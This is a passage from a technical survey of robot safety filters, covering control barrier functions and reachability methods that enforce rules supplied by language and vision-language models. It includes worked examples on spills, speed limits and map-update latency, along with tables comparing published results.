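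In the scene with books, the gripper's median angular speed was 75.39% lower with the cup of water than with the dry sponge. The penalty changes the motion, but a cup that tilts slowly can still spill, and Brunke and colleagues don't report how far the cup tilted.

A tilt limit can also be a hard constraint. Shen, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Execution of Learned Orientation Skills with Conic Control Barrier Functions*, keep an axis of the tool inside a cone:

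h(R) = aᵀRa − cos θ

Here a is a unit vector along the desired direction, such as straight up, R is the rotation away from the upright position, and θ is the largest permitted tilt. The product aᵀRa is the cosine of the current tilt, so h is positive inside the cone and zero on its edge. With θ = 15° and α(h) = 2h, the filter lets the cup tip further at up to 40° per second when the tilt is 5°, 12° per second at 10° and 2° per second at 14°. If a bump pushes the cup to 17°, the barrier requires it to return at about 4° per second or faster, far less than the 90° per second required by the one-step bound. The cone also leaves the robot free to turn the cup about its vertical axis, for example to offer someone the handle, a harmless rotation that the penalty resists.

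Shen and colleagues tested the barrier on a cutting task. They derived a moving cone from five demonstrations, then had six people steer the blade through a haptic device twice each. The participants sometimes deliberately tried to push the blade past the limit. It never left the cone with the filter on, but without the filter it exceeded the permitted angle by an average of 2.2 times that angle. This is good evidence that a hard orientation limit can work on a real arm. However, the optimisation contained no collision barriers that could conflict with the cone, and the limits came from demonstrations, not from a language model.

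Someone or something also has to choose θ, because a yes-or-no answer about rotation contains no angle. The angle at which water spills depends partly on the fill level, which the label "cup of water" doesn't include. In a cylindrical mug with an inner radius of 4 cm, a slow tilt can reach 14° without spilling if the water is 1 cm below the rim, but only 4° if it is 3 mm below. The planner in *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (2024) tilted a 30%-full container by up to 45°, three times the range of the method it was compared with.

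### Spilling by braking

An upright cup can still spill when it accelerates. Under a steady horizontal acceleration a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s² the tilt is 5.8°, enough to spill from a nearly full mug. The filter itself can cause such accelerations. In the earlier example, it cut the gripper's speed from 0.6 to 0.4 m/s. Doing this within one step at 45 Hz would require a deceleration of 9 m/s², although the motors would spread the change over several steps.

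The problem is worst in an emergency stop, the usual fallback when something goes wrong. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, treat the liquid as a pendulum whose rod stays perpendicular to the liquid's surface. Twenty times per second, their controller plans the next two seconds of braking, minimising speed while keeping the angle between the liquid's surface and the cup below a limit. The plan may tilt the cup as it brakes, as a waiter tilts a tray, so a strict rule to keep the cup upright could exclude the best way to stop.

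The tests used a Franka Panda arm carrying water in a cylinder 8 cm wide, with three fill levels and two stopping points. The limit was 5°, and the measured maximum was between 5.0° and 6.2°, compared with 8.3° to 26.4° for a controller that braked smoothly but ignored the liquid. The spill-free stop took about 1.0 s instead of 0.7 s at one stopping point, and the two controllers were equally fast at the other. If the hazard is a person's hand, stopping 0.3 s sooner could matter more than preventing a spill.

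The method also requires information about the container. When the team made the pendulum 50% too long, the water reached 7.7°. Hynninen and Kyrki note that the model fits cylinders and boxes, while many real mugs have more complex shapes.

### Caution and speed limits

Brunke and colleagues implement caution by shrinking α. In a demonstration with a cup of water and books, they set the level of caution by hand and compared α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4. At any given position, the second function lets the gripper approach the boundary at only a quarter of the speed the first allows. The boundary doesn't move, so the gripper can eventually come just as close.

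In the one-dimensional example, reducing α to a quarter of its value lowers the permitted approach speed from 0.4 to 0.1 m/s at a distance of 0.2 m. If the operator keeps pushing, the gripper is still 7.4 cm away after two seconds instead of 0.4 cm. But the filter does not limit motion parallel to the edge, so a gripper also moving at 0.3 m/s in that direction has a total speed of 0.32 m/s.

"Move slowly near people" therefore needs its own limit, on speed in every direction:

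‖v‖ ≤ v_max

This limit is curved, while a quadratic programme requires linear constraints. Hynninen and Kyrki handle the Panda's own speed limits by restricting each of the three axes to v_max/√3, so a limit of 0.1 m/s becomes 0.058 m/s per axis. This guarantees the overall limit but makes the arm slower than necessary when it moves along a single axis. The limit also has to take effect before the robot reaches the person, because slowing from 0.6 to 0.1 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 17.5 cm.

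Feng and colleagues enforce rules such as "move slowly near the bed" for mobile robots. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) limits the kinetic energy of robot arms that people hold and guide. The limit applies to the whole arm, so it covers a fast elbow as well as a fast gripper.

### A caution score from a vision-language model

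Brunke and colleagues' LLM chooses between caution and no caution. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a continuous score instead. Its system, AlphaAdj, steers a wheeled robot around obstacles at known positions. A small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives only the camera image and a question about how strongly, from 0 to 1, the robot should yield to what is ahead.

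AlphaAdj supplies the beginning of the number and reads the probability the VLM assigns to each possible next digit, instead of waiting for a written answer. The score s is the probability-weighted average of these digits, divided by 10. If the VLM assigns 30% to the digit 4, 60% to 5 and 10% to 6, the score is 0.48. An S-shaped curve then stretches the middle of the scale and turns s into a value s̃ between 0 and 1.

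A separate calculation sets an upper limit on α from geometry and motion alone:

α_cap = (0.20 + 0.40q²) / (1 + v/0.5), kept between 0.20 and 0.60

Here v is the robot's speed in m/s, and q is the clearance to the nearest obstacle divided by 1.5 m, with a maximum of 1. The score then determines how far below the cap α should be:

α = 0.05 + (α_cap − 0.05)(1 − s̃), but at least 0.10

At 0.25 m/s, with at least 1.5 m of clearance, α is capped at 0.40. The table gives scores that Chen and Chandra measured for different things in the same position, and the α that their formula produces for each under this cap.

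| In view | Caution score | α |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 0.357 | 0.29 |
| Barrel | 0.479 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.513 | 0.18 |
| Hospital bed | 0.553 | 0.16 |
| Three people across the path | 0.607 | 0.13 |

The caution scores are mostly in a sensible order, but the differences are small. A barrel scores almost as high as a person, so the robot would slow down for little reason in a warehouse aisle with barrels but no visible people. On five matched pairs of images, the average gap between the scores for a person and an object was 0.14 for Qwen and 0.80 for GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 is too slow for this control loop.

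A wrong score does less damage than a wrong region. For a stationary obstacle, any positive α keeps h from becoming negative, so if the VLM scores a person like a box, the robot still avoids a collision but leaves less room. If the latest score is more than 1.8 s old, AlphaAdj falls back to the cap alone. Since the cap is the largest α allowed, losing the VLM makes the robot less careful around people.

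In simulation, Chen and Chandra replaced a harmless object with a person and changed nothing else. AlphaAdj kept 1.14 m from the object and 1.55 m from the person, while three methods that don't use images treated both alike. AlphaAdj's path around the object was 1.4% longer than with the cap alone, compared with 5.0% longer for a fixed α cautious enough to leave the person similar room.

The extra room helped when the person moved. When a person walked across the robot's path, the robot collided with them at walking speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 m/s using the cap alone, but avoided collisions up to 0.85 m/s using AlphaAdj. In a cluttered warehouse where a standing person suddenly began to walk, AlphaAdj avoided contact in every trial, while all three alternatives collided in every trial. These sudden-motion tests show that semantic caution can prevent a collision, but not how often it does, because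 the paper highlights particular conditions from a wider sweep.

The team also ran AlphaAdj on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. As the robot approached a person, the score rose, α fell, and the robot steered around them. The paper doesn't report clearances or a success rate for this encounter, so the test mainly shows that the system runs on real hardware.

### Pointing, striking and gripping

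Slowing down with a knife, as in Brunke and colleagues' example of a behavioural rule, doesn't control where the blade points. Holding the gripper at its pick-up orientation doesn't either, since a person can walk round to the sharp end. A pointing rule needs a cone that the blade must stay out of:

h = cos θ − bᵀd

In this constraint, b is the direction of the blade and d is the direction from the knife to the person. *Distributed Collision-Free Motion Coordination on a Sphere* (2020) defines barriers for keeping an axis inside or outside a cone. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) uses similar barriers to keep a sensitive instrument from facing two fixed directions. A person is harder to avoid because d changes as they move. When someone walks past at 1 m/s, 1 m from the knife, d turns at 57° per second, and the wrist may have to turn that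 fast to keep the blade away.

Some rules concern the whole motion. A humanoid robot may punch a training bag but not a person, even though its joints move in almost the same way. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, filter the output of motion generators, which are learned models that turn text into whole-body motion. For each written rule, the generator produces one unsafe example and one safe example. Each motion is a long list of numbers, so the two examples are points in a space with many dimensions. The barrier measures how far a proposed motion x has moved from the safe example towards the unsafe one:

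h(x) = −(x − x_safe) · n

where n is the unit vector from the safe example to the unsafe one. The filter applies this barrier only if the command or an object in view makes the rule relevant.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter with four generators and counted bursts of fast, extended limb motion as dangerous. The filter reduced the rate of these bursts by 90% for three generators and by 80% for the fourth, and it preserved 88 to 100% of harmless motions. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, it redirected punches aimed at a person and interrupted a punch when a person came into view. But h ≥ 0 only means that the motion is on the safe side of a plane defined by two examples, which doesn't prove that the fist will miss.

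Fragile objects need a limit on force, but the grip must still be strong enough to hold them. For a paper cup of coffee weighing 270 g, held between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the minimum is about 2.6 N per finger. If a model cautiously proposes a limit of 2 N, the robot will drop the cup, so a tighter limit isn't always safer. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling*, Xie, Conway and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs for the forces and torques needed to open and close a lid and to push a cup or a chair. The robots succeeded in 51% of 220 trials. These forces were for performing the tasks, not for setting safety limits, but the result is a reason to check a force from a VLM before using it for either purpose.

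### When the robot picks something up

Brunke and colleagues' rules depend on the held object, so they change when the gripper closes. If the cup was standing close to the keyboard, the arm may already be inside the new forbidden column when the rule takes effect. The filter would then make the arm retreat immediately while holding a full cup, as it does after a bump.

The stored reference orientation can also be wrong. If a person hands the robot a cup at a slant, the penalty keeps the cup slanted. The rules depend on the object's label, so a cup that the robot has just emptied is still treated as a "cup of water" until the software changes the label. Pouring requires a further change that lets the robot tip the cup only when it is above a glass.

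*CollaBot* (2025), a system in which several robots carry furniture together, uses a VLM to infer rules such as keeping a table horizontal if there are things on it. The VLM works from images taken before the task begins, so the rule reflects what was on the table then.

### When limits conflict

Standing still satisfies every barrier condition if the robot controls its velocity directly, it is inside all its safe sets, and nothing around it moves, because dh/dt is then 0. Conflicts arise when one of these assumptions fails: a person moves, the robot has momentum, or a new rule is added that the arm is already breaking.

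Suppose a hand approaches the gripper from the right, and the filter must move the cup left at 0.10 m/s or faster to keep clear of it. The column above the laptop is 3 cm to the left, so with α(h) = 2h the cup may move left at no more than 0.06 m/s. If the arm can't escape in another direction, no command satisfies both rules. Mousavi and colleagues analyse cases like this, where several barriers put different bounds on the same direction of motion. For linear systems, they can certify in advance a set of states in which the bounds never conflict. A rule that a VLM adds during the task would need a new certificate.

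Otherwise, the filter has to relax a rule, and a slack variable δ measures by how much. The laptop's limit becomes v ≤ 0.06 + δ, and the optimisation makes δ as small as possible. The cup then moves at 0.10 m/s with δ = 0.04, which protects the hand but exceeds the laptop's original limit. If both rules had slack with equal weights, the optimisation would choose 0.08 m/s and violate both.

Luo and colleagues avoid such compromises by solving a sequence of quadratic programmes. Strict limits, such as collision avoidance and joint limits, apply throughout. Each later programme is restricted to commands that preserve the results of the earlier ones, so a less important rule can never weaken a more important one. The designer chooses the order, and in their example the way the arm feels to the person holding it ranks above the limit on kinetic energy. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based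 Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) ranks parts of the body. It gives priority to the constraint for the head and allows slack in the one for the hand, so a robot that can't avoid both hits the hand rather than the head.

Slack can let the robot violate a constraint even when the rules don't conflict. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a quadratic penalty generally leaves a little slack at any finite weight once a constraint is active, and that forward invariance is guaranteed only while the slack is zero. In the one-dimensional example, an operator who keeps pushing at 0.3 m/s ends up 15 mm inside the forbidden region if the weight on δ² is 10, and 0.15 mm inside if it is 1,000. The second error is smaller than most camera errors, so a high weight may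 be good enough in practice.

Yang and colleagues avoid infeasibility by measuring all their rules from the same safe example, so moving towards it satisfies every rule at once. Their solver still uses a quadratic penalty for numerical stability, which leaves a small, calculable violation. A robot arm among moving people has no equivalent safe point, because even stopping can be unsafe if someone is about to walk into it.

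Brunke and colleagues soften only the orientation rule and give all their barriers equal priority. If the LLM wrongly marks the space above a closed plastic box as off-limits, the filter treats that space as strictly as a real obstacle. Giving priority to avoiding people over avoiding semantic regions would let the arm retreat through the space above the box. It would also let the arm carry a full cup over a laptop when that is the only way to avoid someone's hand, but most people would probably accept that.

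## Reachability, predictive and learned filters for rules given in words

Each limit described so far applies to a position, an angle or a speed. The rule "move slowly near the bed" combines a place with a speed, and a user may give it when the robot is already driving towards the bed. As with the speed limit near people, the robot has to start braking before it reaches the slow zone.

A Hamilton-Jacobi value function accounts for braking distance, but engineers usually compute it in advance for one set of forbidden states, and each new instruction changes that set. For a barrier function on a robot with momentum, engineers also have to check in advance that a permitted command exists at every state in the safe set. Santos and colleagues rerun the reachability computation while the robot drives, which is practical for a robot with few state variables. Other filters compute a new plan at every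 control step, or are trained on examples to take the rule as an input.

### A template for place and speed

In Feng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o turns each instruction into a JSON record with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum forward speed and a maximum turning speed. For the bed, the record might contain a buffer of 1 m and a maximum forward speed of 0.3 m/s. Vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs" use the same fields, so GPT-4o has to choose the numbers. It is prompted to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another.

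To find the bed, the software combines two segmentation models. ClipSeg can find the image area that matches almost any phrase, but its outlines are coarse. Mask2Former draws accurate outlines but doesn't link them to the user's words. The software keeps a Mask2Former region only if its intersection over union with the ClipSeg area exceeds a threshold. It then uses depth data to turn the region into a 3D model, which it keeps when the object leaves the camera's view, and flattens the model onto a floor map. Given "don't go under the standing desk", the software can therefore mark the floor under the desk as forbidden even though it is free of obstacles.

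Each rule then gets a failure function l, which is positive while the robot obeys the rule. For a forbidden region, l is the distance d to the region minus the buffer b. For the bed, leaving out the turning speed, it is

l = max(d − b, v_max − v)

A maximum is positive if at least one of its terms is positive, so the robot obeys the rule if it is far away or slow. With the record above, a robot 2 m from the bed at 1.2 m/s has margins of 1.0 and −0.9, so l is 1.0 and the robot complies. At 0.6 m and 0.2 m/s the margins are −0.4 and 0.1, so it still complies. At 0.6 m and 1.2 m/s both margins are negative, so it breaks the rule. To combine several rules, the software takes the minimum of their functions, which is positive only if the robot obeys them all.

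The paper's formula subtracts the buffer from the whole maximum, which would also tighten the speed limit. With a buffer of 0.2 m, the limit of 0.3 m/s would fall to 0.1 m/s. Subtracting the buffer from the distance alone, as above, gives the intended meaning.

### Scoring possible futures

The filter judges a state by the best future it can find from there:

V = max over command sequences of (min over time steps of l)

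The filter starts from the best sequence from the previous control step, simulates 50 random variations of it and scores each by its lowest value of l. It then repeats the search around the best result. Suppose braking gives values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, while turning away gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. Braking scores 0.3 and turning away scores 0.1, so the filter chooses braking as its backup plan.

Feng and colleagues built two filters on this score. The switching filter passes the nominal command if its predicted score is above 0.25, a threshold that corresponds to the radius of the robot's base. Otherwise it executes the first command of the backup plan. The blending filter scores 25 preset commands, discards those that would lower the score too quickly, and picks the remaining command closest to the nominal one. Its condition resembles that of a barrier function:

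V_new − V ≥ −γV

The paper sets γ to 5. This is presumably a rate per second, since a rate of 5 per step would allow the score to become negative. At 20 control steps per second, the score could fall by at most a quarter in each step. The switching filter took 2 ms on average and the blending filter took 10 ms. Blending made speed changes smoother for rules about pace but made less difference for forbidden regions.

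Neither filter formally guarantees recursive safety, as Feng and colleagues state. Recursive safety means that a robot with a safe plan now will still have one at the next step. The guarantee is missing because the planning horizon is finite and random sampling can miss a safe sequence that exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter provides it by making every plan end in a terminal set. Feng and colleagues instead rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps, since a stationary robot obeys every speed limit and enters no new region. Stopping would not help with a rule such as "don't block the doorway", or if a person walked towards the robot, a case their paper excludes by assuming a static environment.

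### Results by type of rule

Feng and colleagues tested 22 single or combined instructions in simulated homes, gardens and public rooms, with five trials each. Semantic safety is the share of trials in which the robot never broke the user's rule. Success also required the robot to avoid collisions and reach its goal within 35 seconds.

| Type of rule | Trials | Success | Semantic safety | Semantic safety, geometric filter only |
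|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone ("avoid the swimming pool") | 20 | 90% | 100% | 25% |
| Spatial relation ("avoid going beneath the table") | 25 | 92% | 100% | 80% |
| Buffer ("maintain 0.25 m margin from cars") | 10 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Pace ("move slowly near the sofa") | 30 | 90% | 93% | 17% |
| Combination of rules | 15 | 73% | 93% | 33% |
| Intent ("be extra careful near stairs") | 10 | 60% | 100% | 0% |

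These percentages amount to three broken rules and 14 timeouts in 110 trials. In half of the timeouts, perception had made a forbidden region too large, and in the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner although a path existed. Spurious constraints and excessive caution were more common than violations, especially for the vague instructions about intent.

The other baseline combined Santos and colleagues' perception method with Feng and colleagues' predictive filter. It respected 70% of forbidden zones and timed out in 45% of those trials, mainly because it marked too much of the scene as forbidden. It could not express rules about buffers or speed.

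The simulated trials were easier than real use. The simulator supplied noise-free sensor data, and the path planner already routed the robot around the semantic regions, so the results don't isolate the filter's contribution. The team also gave every instruction at the start of the trial, so the results don't show how well the system handles a rule given while the robot is driving. In a real office, a TurtleBot 2 obeyed the standing-desk rule and reached its goal despite noisy depth data, while the robot with the geometric filter tried to drive under the desk. The paper reports no success rate for this test.

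### Learning what a failure looks like

The template works for distances and speeds, but it has no field for "don't spill the sweets". An engineer would struggle to write a failure function for the contents of an open bag, but anyone can see in a photograph that sweets are on the table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn the failure set from labelled images.

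Their method first trains a world model on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions. The world model compresses each image into a latent state z, a vector of a few hundred numbers, and predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier ℓ(z) then learns from examples to give positive values to safe states and negative values to failures. Finally, reinforcement learning approximates the reachability value inside the world model's predictions:

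V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′))

where z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose the arm has just yanked the bottom of the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ may be 0.4. But if even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, then V is −0.2 as well, and a spill is already unavoidable. The filter must switch to its learned avoiding action before V reaches zero.

The learned monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 out of 1. F1 combines the share of unsafe states the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. In a test on a real Franka arm, people using remote control could freely grasp and lift an open bag of Skittles, while the filter corrected motions that would have spilled them.

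Nakamura and colleagues claim assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and classifier. If the recordings contain no paper bags, the predicted effect of pulling on one may be wrong, and the error will carry through to the reachability calculation. The rule is also fixed during training, so a filter trained to prevent spilled sweets cannot enforce "don't topple the vase" without new labels and retraining.

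### One filter for many instructions

Tabbara and colleagues avoid retraining for each rule by including the sentence in z. The vision-language model inside the policy π0.5 processes the camera images, the robot's joint data and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The software averages the resulting vectors into one with 2,048 entries. From this vector, a critic estimates the worst future safety margin for a proposed action, and an actor learns which actions keep that margin high. At run time, the filter passes the nominal action if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, it samples alternatives from the actor and from near the nominal action. Among those with estimates above the threshold, it chooses the one closest to the nominal action.

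The simulated tests covered three tasks. In Safe Grab, the arm had to carry a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects. In Safe Wipe, it had to clean a patch of dirt under the same kind of restriction. In Stack Blocks, each sentence named the colour of the next block to grasp, and the nominal controller always reached for a wrong one first. Tabbara and colleagues ran each task in 50 scenes, once with the filter using camera images and once with it using exact object positions and an explicit code for the rule.

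| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: episodes with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: episodes with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: share of dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: complete stack | 0% | 48% | 52% |
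| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| Four blocks: complete stack | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The filter steered the gripper to the right block in most episodes, but it was poor at avoiding objects. Perception errors were only part of the cause, since the robot still collided in nearly half of the Safe Grab and Safe Wipe episodes when the filter received exact positions. The remaining errors must come mostly from the learned critic and actor. "Avoid the milk box" is a plain distance rule, which an ordinary barrier could enforce once the box's position is known. A learned filter is more useful for preventing spills and toppling, which these tasks didn't cover.

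To check whether the filter responded to the sentence, the team steered the arm towards a named obstacle and then towards an object that the sentence did not mention. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the named obstacle in 26% of runs and the unmentioned object in 74%. With objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 48 to 8 percentage points. In Safe Wipe, it shrank only from 18 to 14 points. Transfer was best for new colours in the three-block task, where 82% of episodes still had the correct order. With four blocks, transfer was weaker, and the share fell from 64% to 44%. When the team replaced two of the three blocks with cylinders in new colours and changed the sentences to name the shape, 72% of episodes kept the correct order. But every sentence was still an instruction to avoid or grasp a named object, so the experiment did not test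 new kinds of rule.

### Training on a vision-language model's scores

Tabbara and colleagues trained their critic on distances from the simulator, which would not be available in a real kitchen. They considered replacing those distances with a VLM's judgement and tested eleven models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations. Qwen3-VL-8B classified every image as safe.

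*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B to supply the safety margin, asking it for graded scores on separate questions instead of a single verdict. For a wheeled robot, the model rates each frame on the closeness of the nearest obstacle, the robot's heading, contact, occlusion and room to manoeuvre. The software takes a weighted sum of these ratings and calibrates it with logistic regression, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. The calibrated score replaces the measured distance when a reachability critic learns which states are still recoverable.

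ShieldVLA uses this critic to fine-tune a vision-language-action policy. Where the critic's value is high enough, the policy learns only from the task reward. Elsewhere it learns only to raise the critic's value. No filter runs after training, so nothing corrects the policy's mistaken commands.

In five simulated environments, the policy's safety cost was 21% to 74% lower than that of SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises expected violations throughout training, and its success rate was 9 to 20 percentage points higher. For a TurtleBot among obstacles, the success rate rose from 34% to 54%, and the average cost per episode fell from 14.6 to 6.9.

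When Tayal and Nambi replaced the VLM's scores with a plain record of collisions, the TurtleBot's cost was lower still, at 2.8, but its success rate was 31%. The same happened with a robot arm. In these two environments, the VLM's scores made the policy less cautious rather than safer. In frames just before contact with an obstacle, the scores ranked unsafe states above safe ones barely better than chance, at 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rose to 0.61 after a larger VLM had proposed extra questions. Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical, not formal.

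### Checking the paths of several robots

Reachability analysis can also run forwards, to compute everywhere a particular command could take the robot. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A VLM describes the shared scene from the first robot's images, and the software converts the description into obstacle regions and a safe corridor on the floor. An LLM proposes a step such as "proceed" or "hold", which the software turns into a candidate command for each robot.

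The checker then predicts each robot's possible positions over the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for bounded disturbances. It represents them as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that a computer can move, stretch and add together with little computation. It approves a command only if these positions avoid the obstacle regions, stay inside the corridor and do not overlap the other robot's.

In a test at a stairwell, the camera system detected no obstacle in 361 consecutive decision cycles, so the obstacle check passed every time. But the corridor check rejected every command because the stairs were not part of the safe floor. In an office with a clear path, the checker approved motion in 56% of cycles. These rates show that the checks respond to the scene, but they do not measure how many decisions were correct. None of the four test scenarios was designed to test the check between the two robots.

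The data are also a reason not to shrink a safety margin when the VLM is confident. The VLM's average confidence was highest for people, who were also the closest objects, at 0.9 m on average. A margin that shrank with confidence would have been smallest around them. Distance to the nearest object explained 37% of the variation in the system's own risk score, while the VLM's confidence explained only 9%.

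### What each family needs and promises

| Filter family | What a new rule requires | What the method promises | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A suitable h and proof that a permitted command always exists | Invariance, if h, the robot model and perception are correct | The region and each inequality |
| Precomputed reachability | A new value function | The largest safe set for the given rule and robot model | The value at each state, for small systems |
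| Feng and colleagues' predictive filter | A completed template | No formal guarantee | The record, the floor map and the backup plan |
| Dwedar and colleagues' forward check | New regions on the floor | Predicted positions that contain the real ones, if disturbances stay within their bounds | The regions, the predicted positions and the check that failed |
| Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter | Labelled images and retraining | An assurance relative to the training data, if training finds the optimal solution | The classifier's labels and the predicted failures |
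| Tabbara and colleagues' language-conditioned filter | A sentence of a familiar type | No guarantee | The critic's value for a scene and a sentence |
| Tayal and Nambi's fine-tuning | New scoring questions and retraining | No guarantee, and no filter at run time | The VLM's scores during training |

On this evidence, an explicit template is the better choice for a rule about distance or speed, because an engineer can inspect each step separately. When a learned critic outputs a wrong value, the engineer cannot tell from the value alone whether the sentence, the image or the training caused it. Learned filters are most useful where nobody can write the failure function. The published success rates do not show which approach works better, because the teams used different robots, tasks and sensors.

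### When corrections confuse the policy

A filter can keep a robot safe but still cause it to fail its task. Hu and colleagues observed that a filter's corrections can push the arm into positions that are rare in a learned policy's training data. The policy's next command is then unreliable, so the filter may have to correct it again, which can move the arm even further from familiar positions. In Tabbara and colleagues' stacking task, the filter sometimes moved part of the arm out of the camera's view, so the critic also lacked some necessary information.

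In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that followed the ellipsoid method of Hu and colleagues on a real Franka arm. The tasks were to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. Without the filter, π0.5 collided in every trial but still completed 30% of the sponge trials and 45% of the drawer trials. With the filter, it never collided but completed only 5% of the trials in each task. Hu and colleagues had found in simulation that filtering raised π0.5's overall success. The difference probably depends on how far the filter must divert the arm, since Huang and colleagues' obstacles always forced a detour.

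Their remedy changes the demonstrations, not the filter. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, 150 of which differed between the versions. In the "varied paths" version, people moved the arm along curved or sideways-shifted routes with no obstacle present. In the "avoidance" version, they moved it over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 trials that the robot completed without a collision.

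| Policy and task | No filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so the gain came from their variety. The gain also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on avoidance demonstrations for the sponge task and ordinary ones for the drawer task, it completed 65% of the drawer trials run with the safety filter.

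The filter was still necessary with the better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Another option is to slow the arm along the policy's planned path, which keeps it in familiar positions. But braking cannot take the arm around an obstacle, so if the direct route for a mug passes over the laptop, the arm will stop at the edge of the forbidden column and stay there. A semantic filter that permits a detour needs a policy that can finish the task from the other side of the laptop, which the policy won't have learned to do if every demonstration took the straight route.

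## Slow models in a fast control loop

A rule about the laptop is useful only if the filter receives it before the mug gets there. In Ravichandran and colleagues' system, the controller works in steps of 0.1 s, but the VLM takes 4.37 s on average to answer. The filter therefore issues more than 40 commands between answers, all based on a map that may be out of date.

### A barrier that changes with time

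The basic barrier condition treats h as a function of the robot's state alone. If a person walks towards the robot, or the software redraws a region, h also changes while the robot stands still. Writing the barrier as h(t, x) splits its rate of change into two parts:

dh/dt = ∂h/∂t + ∇h · dx/dt

The filter controls only the second part, through the robot's motion dx/dt. That motion has to make up for the first part, so the condition becomes

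∇h · dx/dt ≥ −α(h) − ∂h/∂t

Suppose a gripper is h = 0.2 m from a person's hand, the hand approaches at 0.3 m/s, and α(h) = 2h. Then ∂h/∂t is −0.3, and the gripper may approach at no more than 2h − 0.3, or 0.1 m/s. At 0.15 m it has to stop, and at 0.1 m it has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. A filter that leaves out ∂h/∂t would allow 0.4 m/s at 0.2 m. If the operator kept commanding the maximum permitted speed, the gripper would touch the hand after about 0.4 s. To include ∂h/∂t, the filter needs a current estimate of the hand's speed, which a model that answers every few seconds can't supply.

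A map update is harder to handle because h jumps. If the VLM reports a wet-floor sign and the new region covers the robot, h might fall from 0.8 to −0.3 m between two control steps. To cancel that drop within 0.1 s, the robot would have to move at 11 m/s.

One remedy is to phase the new map in gradually. Safari and Hoagg (2024) do this in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments*, for robots that build a new barrier from sensor data, such as lidar scans, at regular intervals. In the simplest version, the filter uses a weighted average of the two latest barriers:

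h = η · b_new + (1 − η) · b_old

The weight η rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over one update period. In the example, h reaches zero when η is 0.73, so a deadline for leaving the region replaces the jump. The filter can account for this because ∂h/∂t is known in advance.

The guarantee requires each map to remain truly safe until it drops out of the average, which takes two update periods in this version. Safari and Hoagg therefore surround every detected obstacle point with a disc of radius 2vT, where v is the highest speed an obstacle can reach and T is the update period. If people move at up to 1.5 m/s and the robot scans ten times a second, the radius is 0.3 m. With an update every 4.1 s, it would be 12.3 m, which would leave no free space in most buildings.

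Blending also doesn't help when the VLM has overlooked a hazard. If the old map wrongly marked the wet floor as safe, the guarantee's assumption was already false, and blending only delays the correction.

### Safe initialisation

Ravichandran and colleagues exclude the jump by assuming that perception identifies an unsafe region before the robot enters it. Formally, if the robot is in the safe set when h is updated, the update must not classify its current position as unsafe. They call this assumption safe initialisation, although it has to hold at every update, not just at the start.

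Taken literally, the assumption would also hold if the VLM never detected the wet-floor sign, because no update would mark the robot's position as unsafe. The robot would therefore satisfy the barrier condition while standing on the wet floor.

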